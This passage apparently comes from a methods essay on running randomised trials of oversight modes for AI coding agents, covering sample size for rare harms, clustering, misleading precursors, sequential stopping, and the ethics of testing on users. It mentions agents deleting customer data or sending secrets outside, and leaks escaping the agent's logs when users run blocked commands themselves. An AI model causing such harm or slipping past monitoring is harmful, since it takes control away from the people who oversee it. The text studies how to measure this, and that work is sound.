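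AI appeared to reduce task time by 18% among developers from the earlier study and by 4% among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI.

In a trial of oversight modes, the direction of the bias would be harder to predict. People who refuse to go back to manual approval may run the longest and riskiest jobs, but they may also be the most skilled at supervising an agent.

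METR also had a problem after assignment, which it judged less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The preference-trial example shows why it matters whether people drop out before or after assignment. Suppose everyone who prefers auto mode refuses to join before the company assigns modes. The trial then finds an effect of −6 per 10,000 sessions, which is correct for the people who took part but not for users in general. If they instead join but quit when assigned to manual approval, the manual group contains only people who prefer it, with a rate of 20, while the auto group still has a rate of 10. The trial then finds an effect of −10, which is larger than the true effect on anyone.

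A company should follow everyone it assigns, report how many people in each group declined or dropped out, and compare these people's earlier work with that of the people who stayed. If too few people volunteer for a trial of fixed modes, the company can randomise the default instead. This avoids most of the problem because nobody has to give up the mode they prefer.

METR is considering several changes to its design, including shorter experiments with higher pay. Another option is to assign each developer to one condition for all their tasks. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the comparison would be less precise. METR could also give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop people from selecting them. However, a study of oversight modes that did this would miss any change in what people delegate.

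## Make a trial of rare harms large enough and safe to run

Random assignment removes the baseline difference between modes, but a trial can still record too few harms to compare them. If serious harm occurs in one session in a thousand, tens of thousands of sessions may contain only a few dozen harmful ones. Size also matters ethically, because a trial too small to show which mode is safer exposes people to any extra risk for no benefit.

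### How many sessions a trial needs

Suppose 0.10% of sessions under manual approval contain serious unintended harm, and a company wants to detect a fall to 0.05% in auto mode. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real difference of this size. For each arm, or group, of the trial, the standard formula is

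sessions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 47,000 sessions per arm, with about 47 harmful sessions expected in one arm and 24 in the other.

If people can switch modes, the assignment may change the mode in only half of sessions. The trial would then compare rates of 0.10% and 0.075%. Because the difference is half as large, the trial would need about 219,600 sessions per arm, 4.7 times as many as without switching.

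Sessions by the same user also tend to resemble each other, so twenty sessions from one person give less information than one session from each of twenty people. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, describe the usual correction, which multiplies the sample size by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of sessions per user and ρ is the intra-user correlation, the share of the variation in harm that comes from differences between users. With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

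| Harm rates in the two arms | Sessions per arm, ignoring clustering | Sessions per arm, with clustering | Users per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 92,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.10% and 0.075% | 220,000 | 428,000 | 21,400 |

A trial that counts harm per user over a fixed period needs about the same number of users, provided the mode doesn't change how many sessions they run.

For such a rare outcome, a correlation of 0.05 means that harm is highly concentrated among a few users. The correlation would be roughly this high if 2% of users had a 5% chance of harm in every session and everyone else had none. Rutterford and colleagues advise against relying on this correlation when the proportion is very small. Their alternative uses k, the standard deviation of users' harm rates divided by the average rate. If k is 1, the trial needs about 48,000 sessions per arm instead of 92,000.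 A company should therefore use its past records to estimate how concentrated harm is before it chooses the trial's size.

Uneven use makes clustering more costly. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, for a study of stroke patients, uses a version of the design effect that allows for this:

design effect = 1 + ρ × [(cv² + 1) × m − 1],

where cv is the standard deviation of cluster size divided by its mean. Suppose a company assigns whole organisations, which run 2,000 sessions each on average, and ρ is only 0.001. With equal sizes, the design effect is 3 and each arm needs about 71 organisations. If a few customers are very large and cv is 2, the design effect rises to 11 and each arm needs about 259.

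Even a trial that meets these targets may measure the effect imprecisely. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* that a study sized only to detect an effect usually can't estimate its size precisely. If the trial with 47,000 independent sessions per arm found exactly the expected fall of 0.05 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.015 to 0.085 points. Auto mode might prevent anywhere from 15% to 85% of serious harm. Narrowing the interval to 0.01 points either side of the estimate would take about 576,000 sessions per arm.

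A company that only wants to show that auto mode is no worse has to choose the largest increase in harm it would tolerate. If both modes truly have a harm rate of 0.10%, ruling out an increase of 0.025 percentage points takes about 198,000 sessions per arm, before adjusting for clustering. A smaller trial that found no difference would not establish that the modes are equally safe.

### What zero harms can show

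A small pilot may record no serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm per session is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

If 3,000 sessions pass without harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.1%, which is the rate assumed for manual approval. The bound is higher for any subgroup. If only 300 of the sessions involved production work, the bound for that work is 1%.

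*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a finding of zero harms. If a grader catches only half of harmful sessions and finds none in n sessions, the upper bound on the harm rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Clustering also weakens the bound, but we can't estimate how strongly harms cluster from a trial in which none occurred. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* therefore calculated the bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1 between repeated treatments of the same child. For 3,000 sessions from 150 users, the same approach gives bounds of about 0.1%, 1% and 2%.

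### Getting more from each session

Stratified assignment sorts users or organisations into similar groups before randomising within each group. It helps most when a few of them account for much of the harm. Suppose ten organisations produce half of all serious harm. If a coin toss assigned each one, the split would be seven to three or more uneven about a third of the time. Stratified assignment can prevent this by grouping the ten together and randomly assigning five to each arm.

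Harm from before the trial can also be a covariate, a characteristic that the analysis adjusts for. If its correlation with harm during the trial is r, adjustment multiplies the required sample by about 1 − r². For a user with 20 sessions and a k of 1, past accidents predict almost nothing, because nearly everyone has had none. For the equal-sized organisations above, with 2,000 sessions in each period, the correlation would be about 0.67, cutting the sample by 44%. Past harm is therefore most useful as a covariate where clustering most increases the required sample.

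Counting less severe harm gives the trial more events, so it needs fewer sessions. If harm of at least moderate severity occurs in 0.5% of sessions and auto mode halves it, about 9,400 sessions per arm are enough before adjusting for clustering, a fifth of the number needed for serious harm alone. But a mode that halves moderate harm may not reduce the worst accidents, so the company should choose its main severity level in advance and report the others separately.

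A precursor is an event that often comes before harm and is more frequent than the harm itself. The most useful one here is probably an executed dangerous action, meaning one that the user didn't request and that ran, whether or not damage followed. A trial would need about 4,700 sessions per arm to detect a drop in the rate of these actions from 1% to 0.5% of sessions.

### When a precursor misleads

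Fewer precursor events are evidence of less harm only if each event is about as likely to cause damage in one mode as in the other. In medicine, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found in 1989 that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

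A precursor can stop predicting harm when one mode blocks that precursor by design, as auto mode does when the agent tries to send code or secrets to an outside destination. For such actions, Anthropic tells users to switch modes or run the command themselves. If a trial used "the agent sent a secret outside" as its precursor, the count in auto mode could fall to nearly zero while secrets still leaked, because some users ran the same command in their own terminal, where the agent's log would not record it.

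The number of dangerous actions executed can also fall without an equal fall in harm if the reviewer mainly stops actions that would have done little damage, as in the earlier example of two reviewers. If executed dangerous actions fell by 60% but the remaining ones were 2.5 times as likely to cause damage, harm would stay the same.

Blocked actions and refused prompts are even worse early signals of harm than executed dangerous actions, because each occurs mainly in one mode. A trial can use executed dangerous actions as an early signal, but it should still count actual damage and report how often those actions led to damage in each arm.

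### Rules that limit the risk

The company should compare only modes that it already considers acceptable for the people in the trial. Manual approval and auto mode both qualify for ordinary work. Bypass mode doesn't, because nobody should be randomly assigned to work without any review.

Participants should keep the right to switch modes at any time. This means the trial needs more participants, as the sample-size table shows, but it protects people who know something about their work that the company doesn't.

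The trial should exclude systems where a mistake would be very serious, such as those that hold patient records or control production infrastructure. Excluding them also means the trial must be larger. In the earlier task-mix example, production work caused 93% of the harm under manual approval. Leaving it out lowers the harm rate from 17.2 to 2 per 10,000 sessions, so the trial needs about 8.6 times as many sessions to detect a halving of the rate. The result wouldn't apply to the excluded work.

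Starting small limits the damage if something goes badly wrong. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a system that releases a feature in stages while a sequential test monitors it. A first stage of a few thousand sessions could reveal a major fault in an oversight mode, such as a classifier that allows everything, but by the rule of three it would be too small to detect a doubling of rare harms.

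Finally, the company should decide in advance what result would stop the trial, and give someone outside the product team the authority to stop it. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes guardrails that end an experiment automatically when a metric crosses a set limit. A single catastrophe, such as the leak of a company's entire source code, should pause the trial for investigation whatever the statistics show.

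### Looking at the results early

A safety rule requires people to look at the results while the trial is running, but an ordinary significance test is valid for only one look. Someone who tests at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of finding a difference when none exists.

Sequential tests solve this. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) develops p-values that remain valid whenever the experimenter decides to stop. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes confidence intervals with the same property, which Adobe built into its commercial service for A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a product). At any given moment, these intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

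A simple version for rare harms needs only a running count. If the arms are the same size and the modes are equally safe, each newly harmed user is equally likely to be in either arm. If auto mode doubles the harm rate, the chance that the user is in the auto arm is 2/3. Start a score at 1 and update it after each newly harmed user:

- multiply by (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3 if the user is in the auto arm
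- multiply by (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3 if the user is in the manual arm.

The trial stops if the score reaches 20. If the modes are equally safe, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls such running measures of evidence e-processes. Counting only the first harm from each user keeps one accident-prone user from ending the trial.

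With 15 harmed users in the auto arm and 5 in the manual arm, the score is (4/3)¹⁵ × (2/3)⁵ ≈ 9.9, so the trial continues. An ordinary test at that point would give a p-value of about 0.04. With 18 and 5, the score is about 23 and the trial stops. The company should run the same test in the other direction, because manual approval may be more harmful. If each test uses a limit of 20, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

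If auto mode doubled the harm rate from 0.10% to 0.20%, this rule would stop the trial after roughly 55 harmed users on average, or about 18,000 sessions per arm. By then, about 18 more users would have suffered harm in the auto arm than in the manual arm. A company that finds this too many can lower the limit and accept more false alarms.

Slow grading adds to the delay. If graders take two weeks to confirm a harm, the trial keeps assigning people for two weeks after the evidence exists. Investigators can pause new assignments sooner by monitoring executed dangerous actions, then use the graded harm to decide whether to resume.

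### Should a company experiment on its users?

Companies often meet less resistance when they change a default for everyone without a trial than when they experiment on their users, which some people think they shouldn't do at all. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) examined this contrast in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), people gave an average rating of 3.93 to printing the list on every doctor's badge, 4.35 to putting up posters, and 2.74 to randomly assigning patients to one or the other.

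In the four experiments where the researchers coded people's explanations, 18% of those who judged a trial complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although it involved no more consent than the trial did.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that assigns desserts containing one or the other, even if none of them objects to experiments as such. They reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios and found that people rated the experiment (3.48) about the same as the policy they liked less (3.44).

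In a later study, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked each person about both policies and the experiment. They found that 24% of 1,955 people objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three options. Some people therefore seem to be averse to experiments themselves, though far from everyone is.

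Meyer and colleagues accept that some objections may be right even if people object inconsistently. People can reasonably want a say before a company changes how an agent treats their files, and the risks in a trial of modes are unequal in ways that users can partly foresee. A developer who reads every prompt may lose protection in auto mode, and an agent could delete the data of customers who never agreed to the trial.

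Many ethicists consider it wrong to assign people to a treatment already known to be inferior. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, so starting new users in manual approval could look like giving them the worse option. The trial could still be defended because none of those measures was a harm rate across all sessions, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for some work. That defence would weaken as evidence for auto mode accumulated. Randomising the order in which users get a new mode avoids much of the problem, because those who wait keep the mode they had.

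A trial can also protect people. If auto mode doubled a harm rate of 0.10%, giving it to everyone would cause 1,000 extra harmful sessions in every million, and without a comparison group the company might not notice. This justifies running a trial, but not hiding it from users. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that most A/B tests carry minimal risk, and suggests seeking consent, or explaining the test afterwards, when the subject is sensitive. A clause in the terms of service is not enough when an agent can delete a database. Users in both arms should get the same plain notice before the trial starts and an easy way to decline.

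### Two disputes in 2026

*Please do not A/B test my workflow* (ramoz, March 2026) drew attention to a hidden test in Claude Code's plan mode. The Anthropic engineer who ran it replied in an online discussion that he had wanted to see whether shorter plans would help people stay within their usage limits. The strictest version, given to a few thousand users, capped plans at 40 lines. It had little effect on usage limits, so he ended the test.

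Many commenters considered such tests normal, while others wanted notice or a way to opt out. One pointed out that hidden tests spoil outside research, because an organisation evaluating Claude Code can't know which version it received. Shortening the plan may also change how well users can oversee the agent, since the plan is one of the things they review most closely. The engineer mentioned no measure of harm in his reply. Companies may therefore already be running trials of oversight without treating them as such.

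The second dispute was about price. In April, Anthropic's public pricing page stopped listing Claude Code as part of the $20 Pro plan. The company's head of growth said this was a test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups, but everyone could see the changed page. In *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, Willison (2026) wrote that the episode had shaken his trust in the company's openness about pricing. Anthropic restored the page within hours and later called the public change a mistake. OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex responded by promising that his team would consult users well before important changes. A badly announced trial of oversight modes could similarly alarm people outside it, and some might change their settings as a result.

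A developer can also be open about changing a setting for everyone. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, described how his team changed the default for how long the model thinks. The team used a dialog to tell users about the change and let them opt out. A randomised trial could use the same kind of dialog.

### What a lab should publish

A lab should publish its protocol before the trial starts and publish its results whatever they are. If labs publish only the trials that favour a new mode, readers will overestimate its safety. METR set a useful precedent with its trial of AI coding tools by publishing the estimates even though it considered them unreliable.

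| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Eligibility, excluded systems, main outcome, sample-size calculation and stopping threshold, with the date of every later change |
| Notice | The exact words users saw, and how they could decline |
| Counts by arm | The numbers of organisations, users, sessions and harmful sessions, not only percentages |
| Harm definitions | The severity scale with examples, the test for whether a user authorised an action, and the grader's error rates in each arm |
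| Mode use | The share of sessions in each mode within each arm, and when people switched |
| Attrition | How many people in each arm declined, opted out or stopped using the product |
| Intervals | Confidence intervals that allow for clustering and repeated looks, and an upper bound wherever the count is zero |
| Other outcomes | Every precursor and severity level named in the protocol, including any that contradict the main result |
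| Null results and early stops | The same details for trials that found no difference or ended early, with the reason for stopping |
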